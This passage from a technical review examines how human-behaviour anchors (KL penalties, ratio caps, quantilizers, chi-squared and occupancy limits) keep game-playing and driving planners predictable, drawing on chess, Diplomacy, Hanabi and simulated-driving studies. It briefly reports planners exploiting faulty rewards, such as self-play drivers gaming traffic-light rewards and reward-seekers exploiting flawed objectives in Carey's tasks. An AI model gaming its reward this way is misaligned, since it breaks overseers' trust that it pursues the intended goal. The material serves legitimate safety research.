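The theory gives an estimate of how much better a rare human move must be to become as likely as a common one under these settings. Tree search approximately maximises an objective whose solution is π(a) = λ·τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to one. After 50 simulations, λ is about c/7, on a scale where a loss is worth −1 and a win 1. A move that people choose 1% of the time therefore becomes as likely as one they choose 99% of the time when it is better by 2λ·(0.99 − 0.01). That is 0.56 at c = 2 and 0.14 at c = 0.5, or 28 and 7 percentage points of winning chances. So with the setting that best predicts strong players, the search overrides a near-universal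 human move only when it evaluates that move as a serious mistake. These figures are rough because a search this short may never try the rarer move.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how a model ranks the moves below its first choice. At c = 1, search correctly predicted 53.8% of the moves of 1900-rated players, against 53.2% for the plain model, but its log loss was no better (1.443 against 1.440). The same happened in Go. At that setting, the planner picked the human move more often but was more confidently wrong when it missed.

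### Diplomacy and Hanabi

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues compared piKL's predictions with human orders from 226 games and had it play against six copies of its own anchor. A seventh copy of the anchor would average 14.3% of the score. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as well as the anchor did and averaged 21.1%. At λ = 0.001, it averaged 52.7%, compared with about 46% for search without a penalty, and predicted human orders about 6% better than that search did. The light penalty probably helped because the other players were themselves human-like.

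The accuracy figure for Diplomacy is calculated over orders to individual armies and fleets, and each order has equal weight. A player with ten units may betray an ally by changing only two orders. If a planner does this where a person would not, its accuracy on that turn falls by only 20 percentage points, as it would if it got the orders for two idle fleets wrong.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, search greatly improved scores with little change in how accurately the model predicted human moves. A model of human players matched 63.6% of human moves and averaged 8.8 points out of 25 when it played with a copy of itself. Adding piKL-style search at λ = 2 lowered accuracy to 62.4% and raised the average score to 21.6. (λ is larger than in Diplomacy because values in Hanabi span a much wider range.) A team that makes three invalid plays scores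 zero, so the search probably gained most of those points by departing from human play in a few critical states, where it avoided damaging plays.

That explanation is a guess, because Jacob and colleagues do not report accuracy by how much was at stake or how unusual the position was. They break down their results by the players' ratings, the time allowed and the final score of the game. A net gain of 1.1 points, like the one for Maia1900, could come from a uniform improvement, or equally from a fall of 20 points in the most critical 5% of positions and a rise of 2.2 points everywhere else. The chess test also leaves out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

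### A tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the approach against human opponents. They trained their agent, Diplodocus, by self-play with the human anchor throughout. They then entered two versions of it, along with two other agents, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

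The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the score and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and came 32nd. An agent trained to exploit the human model, with no penalty on its own moves, averaged 23% and came sixth. Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament shows that Diplodocus plays at expert level but does not prove that the penalty made it better than the exploiting agent. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 too early.

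Diplodocus assumes that the other players act more like humans than it does. To predict their moves, it draws λ for each player from four equally likely values: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and human-like. Bakhtin and colleagues justify the difference by noting that the best response to a group of humans need not resemble human play, and that the other players do not know how the agent actually plays.

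At λ = 0.0001 the penalty has almost no effect. An action to which the anchor gives a one-in-a-million chance becomes as likely as the usual one once it is worth 0.0014 more, or about 0.14% of the total score. Any resemblance to people must therefore come mainly from the candidate moves, which a network that began as a copy of the human model supplies, and from a value network that learned from games among anchored players. Comparing the two versions supports this reading. They differed only in the values of λ used during training and chose their tournament moves in the same way, yet two of three expert reviewers picked the more strongly anchored version as the most human-like of the four agents, while the third picked the other version.

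The reviewers did not know which agent they were judging. One wrote that Diplodocus-Low, the version trained with the weaker anchor, was very human-like but made some plays that were stronger than a person's and unexpected from a person. Another praised Diplodocus-High for slipping into Scandinavia as Austria, and remarked that there could not be much training data for that. A few remarks about selected games are weak evidence, and one of the experts thought Diplodocus-Low very weak. Still, the remarks match the pattern that the theory predicts, and the tournament results contain nothing more systematic on the point. The published measure of human-likeness averages over about 630 games and scores the network that proposes moves, not the agent's final choice of moves.

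### Where elite players leave the human model

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) comes closest to a breakdown by stakes, and it is the best evidence against treating every departure from the anchor as a departure from human behaviour. Matilda predicts human moves and has no reward of its own. It takes the 16 most likely moves from a frozen copy of Maia-3 and has the chess engine Stockfish score each one. A small network, trained on the moves people actually played, then uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The scores can improve the predictions only if people sometimes calculate beyond what Maia-3 has already captured.

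Carlson trained two copies of Maia-3 further on the same data, one with the engine scores and one without. On about 49,000 decisions by players rated above 2800, the copy with the scores had 3.4% lower log loss than the copy without them. The reduction was 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The copy without the scores improved on the original Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The table breaks down the effect of the scores by whether the player chose the engine's top move and whether Maia-3's top move was a mistake, meaning that the engine rated it at least a pawn worse than the best move.

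| Player chose the engine's move | Maia-3's first choice | Decisions | Improvement in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A mistake | 886 | +41.3% |
| Yes | Sound | 23,317 | +21.4% |
| No | A mistake | 1,673 | −3.8% |
| No | Sound | 23,456 | −4.2% |

The 41% figure overstates the improvement. Any model that shifts probability towards the engine's move will do better on decisions where the player chose that move and worse on the others, so sorting decisions by what the player did exaggerates both effects. Combining the rows gives a fairer comparison. Positions where Maia-3's first choice was a mistake make up 5% of the decisions but account for about a third of the total improvement, roughly eight or nine times as much per decision as the rest. A reward-seeking planner has most reason to depart from the anchor in these positions, and strong players depart from it there too. Players rated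 above 2800 avoided Maia-3's mistaken first choice 69% of the time, and those above 3000 did so 83% of the time, against a baseline of 35%.

Cheating could also explain this pattern, since people who secretly consult an engine would produce it too. This is a real concern at the top of the Lichess ratings. In the raw data for players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of decisions came from accounts that were openly programs or that Lichess had flagged. Carlson removed those accounts but could not remove cheats whom nobody had caught. The results for Go make this explanation less likely. Search improved the prediction of professionals' moves by 2.2% in games from 2025 and by 1.8% in games from 2014–15, before any program could have helped a professional.

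### Where search makes prediction worse

Players rated above 2800 did not play the engine's first choice in 51% of their decisions. In those decisions, using the engine scores made predictions of the players' moves about 4% worse. The effect was about the same whether or not Maia-3's first choice was sound.

In the positions where Maia-3's choice was a mistake, the players chose the engine's move 35% of the time (886 of 2,559). If they avoided Maia-3's choice 69% of the time, they made the mistake in about 31% of these positions and played some other move in the remaining 34%. A planner that always played the engine's move would therefore match these players only slightly more often than one that always made the mistake. In Go, the professionals of 2025 chose the search's top move in only 15% of such positions, although the threshold for a mistake there was only one point of score.

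How far to trust the search also depends on whose moves are being predicted. An intermediate version of Matilda, trained on a broad mix of players, was 5.4% worse than Maia-3 at predicting 373 moves by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. After further training on players rated above 3000, it was 6.2% better than Maia-3 on the same moves.

Maia-3's confidence generally does not indicate where experts will depart from its predictions. Matilda's improvement was 3.1% in the quarter of positions where Maia-3 was most confident and 2.9% in the quarter where it was least confident.

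There is less evidence about search for ordinary players than there appears to be. Matilda hardly improves on Maia-3 for players rated below 2800, but it had no engine scores for players below 2500 or for fast games between 2500 and 2800, so its results for those groups do not test search. The table from Jacob and colleagues provides better evidence. Their best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900. In Go, search gave no measurable improvement for strong amateurs. Carlson cautions that the amateur games received a shallower search than the professional ones, and that an effect confined to a few sharp positions would not show up in the average.

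### Searching where people think longer

If experts depart from the human model because they calculate, a planner could calculate in the same positions. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program built on this idea. Its network learned from 91 million human games to predict the next move, the result, and how many seconds a person would spend on the move. Allie runs a number of simulations proportional to the predicted thinking time, 50 on average.

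Because more simulations mean a lower λ, a position that people think about four times as long gets half the λ. Allie's anchor is therefore weakest in the positions people think about longest. This is a sensible way to imitate effort, but it adjusts λ for thinking time rather than stakes, and a high-stakes move can take little thought, as when a player immediately recaptures a queen.

In a study with 2,412 people and 7,483 games, spread over several versions of Allie, the adaptive-search version was on average within 49 rating points of opponents rated from 1000 to 2600. A gap of 49 points gives the stronger side an expected score of 57%. *Chessformer* reports that adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting human moves only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%. Maia-3, which has less than a quarter of the parameters and uses no search, reached 57.1% on the same positions. Improving the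 anchor therefore does more to make typical moves look human than searching over it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Allie's human model on games made of random legal moves, which look nothing like human play. The model's top-ranked move was legal in 99.9% of these positions. When the king was in check, which leaves few legal moves, this fell to 96.6%, compared with 100% in real games. A chess program can discard illegal moves, but a car or a language model has no complete list of the actions that nobody would take.

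### Towards experts, away from the overseer

A planner that departs from its anchor in a critical position may be moving closer to how some people play, but not the people its overseer has in mind. Suppose the overseer is a club player looking at one of the positions where Maia-3's first choice is a mistake. She expects that move with a probability of 65%, the engine's move with 10%, and something else with 25%. Based on the figures above, elite players would choose them 31%, 35% and 34% of the time. A planner that copied the elite players would diverge from her expectations by 0.31 nats, while one that always played the engine's move would diverge by 2.3 nats.

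It would also be 1.05 nats from the elite players, whereas a planner that copied the overseer's expectations would be 0.28 nats from them. As the planner departs further from those expectations, it moves closer to expert play and then past it. Accuracy in the first table rises and falls in the same way. Someone who defends a surprising move by saying that a grandmaster would understand it therefore has to show that the planner has not moved past grandmaster play, and a low λ does not ensure this.

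The best-known departure from human play predates these methods. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind built it to win, not to play like a person, but its search took its prior from a network trained on human games. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the professional players commenting on the match. DeepMind put the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000. A program certain to play it would therefore diverge from human play by 9.2 nats. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

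In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move 78, which AlphaGo had also rated as very unlikely. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but that its estimate of its winning chances did not collapse until about move 87. It then played several moves that commentators considered plain blunders, and lost. Expert spectators had at first suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake too, and they could tell which suspicion was right only after seeing the rest of each game.

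## What has been measured in driving?

Driving, unlike board games, has a physical measure of how badly a departure from human behaviour turns out. Cornelisse and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of an anchored driving planner, entirely in simulation. It is the best evidence so far against the worry that an anchor improves ordinary behaviour but not the worst cases, although the anchor's advantage is less clear in the study's test on hard scenes.

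### Thirty minutes of human driving

The planners learned by self-play in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second traffic recordings. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and got nothing for comfort or a safe following distance. Cornelisse and colleagues fitted anchors to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by the human drivers of Waymo's recording cars. They then trained each planner for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with λ fixed at 0.075 and a penalty on KL(τ‖π), the direction that penalises new actions less.

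The anchors drove badly on their own. When driving one car among recorded traffic, the anchor fitted to 30 minutes of data reached its destination without incident only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for the planner trained with it. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not yet understand how training corrects the anchor's mistakes, or how sensitive the result is to the anchor's quality and entropy.

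The test used 10,000 held-out scenes, in which each planner controlled one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the planner's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the planner's car was moving towards it. The table also includes SMART, a model trained by imitation on the full dataset.

| Planner | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
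|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchor from 10 minutes of data | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART (52 days) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the planner left the road more than twice as often. The combined rate of the two failures fell from 2.7% to 2.1%. The planner may leave the road more often because people rarely drive close to the edge, so an anchor has little data on how to recover from there. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a car that learned by imitation drifting off the road from such a position, while the same network trained by self-play slowed down and steered back. The simulator may also cause some of the road exits. When Cornelisse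 and colleagues replayed the human drivers' actions, rounded to the simulator's grid, 1.2% of the cars left the road.

### Fewer severe crashes

Cornelisse and colleagues measured collision severity by the change in velocity of the planner's own car on impact. The anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 213 to 62. The share of these with a change above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, but the mean fell much less, from 2.1 to 1.8.

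These percentages correspond to 40 or 50 severe crashes without the anchor and about one with it. (They fit totals of 172 and 51 collisions better than 213 and 62, so some collisions may lack a severity figure.) One crash is limited evidence, but even if the true share were 10%, about the highest consistent with one case in 51, it would be less than half the share without the anchor. The anchor therefore reduced severe crashes by a larger factor than it reduced at-fault collisions as a whole.

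Most of this improvement probably comes from driving more slowly. In training, each tenth of a second of delay lowers the value of arriving by 1%, so the unanchored planner drives fast, and its episodes last 3.8 seconds on average. The anchored planner's episodes average 6.4 seconds, over stretches that took the recorded drivers up to nine. The reward penalises a gentle bump as much as a high-speed crash, so it gives the planner no reason to crash more gently. The anchor slows the car in ordinary driving, so the car is already moving more slowly when something goes wrong.

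The severity figures are therefore weak evidence about what the planner does in an emergency. Suppose an evasive manoeuvre would turn an otherwise certain collision into a completed trip, a gain of nearly 2 units of reward, and the anchor gives it a probability of 1%. With λ = 0.075 in the same units, the best policy under a KL(τ‖π) penalty makes the manoeuvre about 96% of the time. Training may not reach that policy. An overseer might well approve of the manoeuvre, but the anchor would do almost nothing to make it predictable.

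The measure also covers only the planner's own car. Under Cornelisse and colleagues' formula, a car travelling at 30 mph changes speed by 16.5 mph if it hits a parked car of equal weight, but by only about 1.6 mph if it hits a pedestrian, so the pedestrian crash counts as minor.

### The hardest 200 scenes

Most of the 10,000 scenes require little coordination. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore ranked held-out scenes by how often the recorded car's path crossed those of other road users, and ran each planner ten times in each of the top 200 scenes. They repeated the test with cars that follow a simple rule for keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The table gives the at-fault collision rates.

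| Planner | Random scenes, replayed traffic | Hard scenes, replayed traffic | Hard scenes, rule-following traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 2.1% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART (52 days) | 1.6% | 2.7% | not tested |

Cornelisse and colleagues write that the anchored planners keep the same margins over the others in hard scenes, but the margins in their figures are smaller there. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate is a third of the unanchored rate in random scenes and just over half in hard ones. SMART's at-fault rate is more than twice the anchored planner's in random scenes and about the same in hard ones, although SMART completed only 43% of the hard scenes without incident, compared with 93% for the anchored planner.

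Anchoring looks more favourable when measured by crash counts instead of ratios. The 30-minute anchor prevents about 23 at-fault collisions per thousand runs in the hard scenes and 14 in the random ones. The benefit is smaller and less consistent against rule-following traffic, where the 3-hour anchor lowers the collision rate by only 0.2 points, less than the standard error of about 0.4.

Some of the collisions were nearly impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut abruptly into the planner's lane. Such crashes happen to every planner, so they shrink the ratio between the planners' collision rates. To account for the whole change in the ratio, they would have to occur in about 1.5% of runs, which would make them more than half of the anchored planner's at-fault collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues do not estimate how many there were.

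The overall collision rate could not have shown a failure in these scenes. If the 30-minute anchor had made no difference in the hardest 200 of 10,000 scenes, the overall at-fault rate would have been only about 0.05 points higher.

The earlier *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) gives the only breakdown by difficulty across a whole set of scenes. It also used 30 minutes of human data, but only 200 training scenes and 140 million steps. Against replayed traffic in those scenes, the unanchored planner collided in 24% of runs and the anchored one in 10%. Where a car's path crossed at least one other, the unanchored planner's collision rate was 40–65%, while the anchored planner's was only about 5–8 percentage points higher than in self-play. More than 70% of the recorded paths crossed no other, so the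 overall average understated the anchor's effect.

That result is consistent with the theory, since high stakes alone do not make a planner depart from its anchor. When two cars meet at a junction, the safest action is usually the one the other driver expects, so the reward and the anchor favour the same choice. Neither study separates the scenes in which the reward and the anchor conflict from the rest.

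### Unfamiliar roads

People had already driven through every test scene, including the hardest 200, so these tests are better evidence about critical states than about states with little human data. Evidence on unfamiliar situations comes from a repeat of the hard-scene test, in which Cornelisse and colleagues kept the 30-minute anchor fixed and trained planners in fewer scenes. With 10 training scenes, the at-fault rate was 34.6% with the anchor and 46.2% without it. The rates were 5.9% and 7.6% with 1,000 scenes, and 2.4% and 4.1% with 10,000. A planner trained in few scenes drove dangerously with or without the anchor, and training in more simulated scenes improved its driving far more than the human data did.

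The anchors' confidence may also drop little in scenes they handle poorly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that their anchor assigned an average probability of 69% to the actions it sampled in scenes from its training data and 66% in new scenes. In the new scenes, it reached its destination less than half the time against replayed traffic. This resembles the false confidence that Rudner and colleagues found in simulated robots. The planner also left the road more often as the penalty for deviating from this anchor grew.

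*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a model of Boston drivers as the anchor for training a planner for Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. A heavier penalty for departing from the Boston model made the driving more realistic on average, but fewer cars reached their destinations because the planner could not adapt as well to the new roads. An intermediate penalty weight (λ = 0.08) gave the best balance.

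More self-play does not necessarily fix the remaining failures. Cornelisse and colleagues increased the training scenes from 10,000 to 50,000, but most planners' collision rates in the hard scenes improved little or not at all. They suggest that nine-second recordings contain too few difficult encounters for the planner to learn from. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *CounterPlay*, for a planner without a human anchor. After 100 billion steps, it still failed repeatedly in certain scenes, mostly by waiting for a gap until time ran out. They restarted the planner from a point before each failure with a more cautious or more aggressive style, then trained it on the attempts that succeeded without harming other vehicles. This resolved many of the timeouts with 1% as many steps as the original training.

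### Divergence only on average

These collision figures don't measure how far the planner departs from human behaviour in a given state. Cornelisse and colleagues track KL divergence from the anchor, but they report it as an average over the course of training. It stays low for the anchored planner and keeps rising for the unanchored one. They don't break it down by scene, so the anchored planner's remaining divergence could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few critical moments.

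Their other measures of human-likeness are averages too. The anchor reduced the average distance between the planner's car and the recorded driver's position at the same moment from 14.1 to 5.9 metres. It also raised the score on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that compares simulated and recorded traffic, from 0.680 to 0.725. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) warns that rare actions such as pulling away from a stop can go badly wrong without affecting average distance, because most of a driving log is smooth travel in a lane.

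*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, trained on the full Waymo dataset and given the entire scene as input. It penalised KL(π‖τ), the stricter direction, and trained the planner for 1 billion steps. The planner scored 0.741 on the same benchmark, against 0.710 for self-play without an anchor and 0.716 with a simpler anchor that had only the planner's own observations. The 0.716 was the better result from trying both KL directions with the simpler anchor, so the direction alone does not explain the difference.

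The quality of the large anchor had little effect on the planner's score. An anchor that scored only 0.636 still produced a planner that scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues conclude that the anchor acts as a loose guide and that the planner improves on it through practice. This is encouraging for typical driving, but two anchors that lead to the same average score could give very different probabilities to actions in rare scenes. The study does not test rare scenes separately.

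The benchmark is least trustworthy when something unusual happens. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which their planner gets a low score for driving safely straight on because the recorded driver turned into a car park. In another scene, sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, and the benchmark penalises a planner for avoiding the crash. A large departure on this measure can therefore be an ordinary alternative to the recorded behaviour, or even an improvement on it.

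### What replayed traffic can show about surprise

A replayed car behaves as if the original driver were still in the planner's place. A collision with it shows that the planner did not fit the space other drivers had left for that driver. Replay is therefore a useful test of whether a planner follows human driving conventions, and it exposes planners that rely on other cars behaving like them. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that an unanchored self-play planner caused the fewest collisions among cars running a policy like its own and the most among replayed human drivers.

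Replay is much less informative once the planner has departed from the recording. Real traffic responds when a car swerves or brakes, as Waymo (2026) explains in an account of its own simulator. A replayed driver does not slow down, and so may hit a car that a real driver would easily have avoided. If the planner swerves across an empty lane, the manoeuvre counts as a success in replay, even if it would have alarmed a passenger.

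The at-fault rule excludes another kind of surprise, because it does not blame the planner for stopping for no visible reason and being hit from behind. Subtracting at-fault collisions from total collisions in the first table leaves 0.6% without an anchor, 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor and 2.5% with the 10-minute one. These extra collisions could come from replayed drivers, who cannot react to a slower car, or from hesitation that would also surprise real drivers. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner they had tuned to be cautious collided slightly more often than a normal one, even among cars that could react.

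Some departures cause no collision. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that their unanchored planners exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Cornelisse and colleagues could not have detected similar behaviour in their anchored planner, because its inputs cover its own car, nearby road users and the road layout, but not the state of the traffic lights. The anchor has the same inputs, so it learns from examples of people stopping at junctions without information about why they stopped.

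Testing surprise directly would require human participants. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their results would transfer to real roads, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest letting people drive alongside the planner in virtual reality. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It limits how far a simulated racing car may depart from expert driving and compares the result with feedback from professional racing drivers. The drivers confirmed that the planner's driving changed with the car's set-up much as their own did, but they were judging expert driving on a track, not predicting what the planner would do in an emergency.

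## Would a different limit on divergence close the gap?

An average KL limit fails in critical states because one large departure there barely raises the average, and in sparse states because the anchor may misrepresent human behaviour. Several proposed limits restrain the planner much more firmly in critical states, but they also block good moves that people rarely make. None of them corrects the anchor, and where the anchor is badly wrong, a stricter limit can make the planner behave less like a person.

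### A cap on the ratio in every state

A designer can cap the ratio π(a)/τ(a) for every action in every state. With a cap of 10, an action that people take 1% of the time can have a probability of at most 10%, however much value the planner expects from it. The local divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If an overseer forecasts with the anchor's probabilities, an action she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance will be taken at most 1% of the time.

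The cap is much weaker over a whole episode, because the ratios multiply. Suppose an accident requires six choices in a row, each of which people make 10% of the time. People have this accident once in a million episodes, but a planner with a cap of 10 can have it every time. The designer could keep the ratio for a whole episode of 100 decisions below 10 by capping each decision at 10^(1/100), or 1.023, but that leaves almost no room to plan. A better method is to cap the running product of the ratios at 10 and let the planner use the full factor of 10 on one decision if it needs to. A one-in-a-million event then stays below one in 100,000 per episode, whereas an average budget of 0.1 nats lets it reach 1.2%.

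A cap limits rare actions whether they are good or bad. If a swerve would prevent a collision but only 1% of drivers would make it, a planner capped at 10 times the human probability swerves at most 10% of the time and crashes at least 90% of the time. Raising the cap to 100 would permit the swerve, but it would also permit every harmful action that people take 1% of the time and the planner overrates.

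*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a related method that clips the ratio of an optimised policy to a safe one at a bound β, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling can undo the clipping. Suppose there are two actions, and the optimised policy takes one of them 99.9% of the time while the safe policy takes it 1% of the time. With β = 10, clipping reduces that action's weight to 0.1, but the other action's weight is only 0.001, so after rescaling the planner still takes the unusual action 99% of the time. With β = 0.01, it does so 9% of the time. To enforce a true cap, the designer would have to give the leftover probability to actions that are still below their caps.

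The method's protection depends on choosing β so that the estimated risk on past data, reweighted to reflect the new policy, stays below a set level. That risk is also an average, and a state that arises once in 10,000 decisions has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 calibration decisions. A human anchor may also not be safe enough to start from, since the driving anchors performed badly on their own.

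### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a planner with a built-in ratio cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this planner, called a quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q of some distribution, such as the actions a person would likely take. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best 1% of human-like behaviour.

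Each action it can choose has at most its original probability divided by q, so π(a) ≤ τ(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and adding up over actions, gives

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a)·c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of copying the anchor, even for a cost the designer never considered. If the cost c is 1 when a certain accident happens and 0 otherwise, the same bound applies to the accident's probability. At q = 0.01, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the anchor has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the planner. The same bound holds for a planner that draws 100 plans from the anchor and carries out the best one, because a harmful plan has only 100 chances to be drawn.

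The bound holds for a single choice. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because the factors for successive decisions multiply. If the planner quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.01, the factor is 100 after one decision, 10,000 after two and a million after three, at which point the bound no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million accident. Quantilizing whole episodes keeps the factor at 100, but the planner can then do no better than the best 1% of human-like episodes.

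Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this approach gives the best guarantee. He splits true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part, and assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average written reward minus k/q. If k is 0.02 and q is 0.1, the average hidden loss is at most 0.2, against 0.02 for pure imitation, so quantilizing improves the guarantee only if the top 10% of actions beat the average written reward by more than 0.18.

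The guarantee fails when the hidden part can be positive. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden good and half do 100 units of hidden harm. The average is zero, so k is zero, but a quantilizer might choose only harmful actions and do 100 units of harm. An overseer worried about a specific event, such as a crash, can still rely on the probability bound.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers were networks that imitated the best-scoring fraction of between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations. They beat pure reward-seekers on every task, because the reward-seekers exploited the faulty rewards. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation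 at driving and at pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that a quantilizer has only samples from human behaviour, not the distribution itself. The top 1% of 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games, too few to show what the best human play looks like.

A planner must randomise to have a ratio cap, but it need not be a quantilizer. *when to use quantilization* argues that planners that maximise a mixture of reward and human-likeness tend to settle on one action, whose hidden loss could be unlimited. The piKL formula avoids this by spreading probability across actions. Its ratio π/τ is at most exp(D/λ), where D is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values. If D is 1, this bound is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and about 10 at λ = 0.43. A large enough λ therefore caps the ratio, but it weakens planning in every state.

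### Chi-squared divergence

Where KL averages the logarithm of π/τ, the chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

χ²(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·(π(a)/τ(a) − 1).

For small departures, χ² is about twice KL. For large ones it is far greater. If the planner always takes an action that people take one time in a million, KL is 13.8 and χ² is about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend χ² because it penalises unfamiliar behaviour more strongly. They mention a 2024 paper by Huang and others that also proposes replacing KL with χ², for training language models on human preferences. They describe that work as primarily theoretical.

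Replacing KL with χ² in the piKL objective changes the best policy from an exponential function of value to a linear one:

π(a) = τ(a)·(1 + (Q(a) − Q̄)/(2λ)),

where Q̄ is the anchor's average value and λ is large enough that no probability is negative. The table applies the different rules to the earlier two-action example, in which people choose the better action 5% of the time. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the χ² penalty a weight of 0.05, which makes them equivalent for small departures.

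| Value gap | KL penalty | KL penalty with a ratio cap of 10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 53% |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, not how much better one is than another. It therefore departs from human behaviour as much on a quiet road as in a high-stakes state. Adding a cap to the KL penalty, or switching to χ², keeps ordinary behaviour human and still limits the departure when stakes are high.

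The difference is greater for rarer actions. If people take an action one time in a million and it is better by 2, the KL planner takes it 99.8% of the time, the χ² planner 0.002% of the time, and the other two 0.001%. To be taken half the time, the action would have to be better by about 50,000 under the χ² penalty, compared with 1.38 under KL.

A χ² limit therefore remains useful even when it applies to the average over decisions. In the earlier example of a state that arises once in 10,000 decisions, a planner that always took a 1% action used less than 1% of a KL budget of 0.05 nats. The same planner would use about 10% of the equivalent χ² budget of 0.1. If people took the action one time in a million, the χ² budget would let the planner take it only about 3% of the time in that state, even if it copied the anchor everywhere else. Over a whole episode, a χ² limit of 0.2 keeps the probability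 of a one-in-a-million event below 0.045%, about a twenty-seventh of what the equivalent KL limit allows.

### Limits on the states a planner visits

All the limits above can apply to action probabilities alone, and small changes in those can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

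μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ],

where γ is a discount factor slightly below one, and the indicator 1(…) equals one when the planner is in state s and takes action a at step t.

In the earlier example, the planner leaves a safe state with a probability of 2% per step, compared with 1% for the base policy. Over 100 steps, all weighted equally, the χ² divergence between their actions averages only about 0.004. But the planner spends 57% of that time outside the safe state, against 37% for the base policy, so the χ² divergence between the states they occupy is about 0.17, some 40 times as large. A limit on occupancy also constrains a planner that steers into a rare state on purpose. Raising a state's share of decisions from one in 10,000 to one in 100 produces a χ² divergence of about 1, even if the planner then acts exactly as people would.

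Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of limit. Suppose the designer's reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, they show that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

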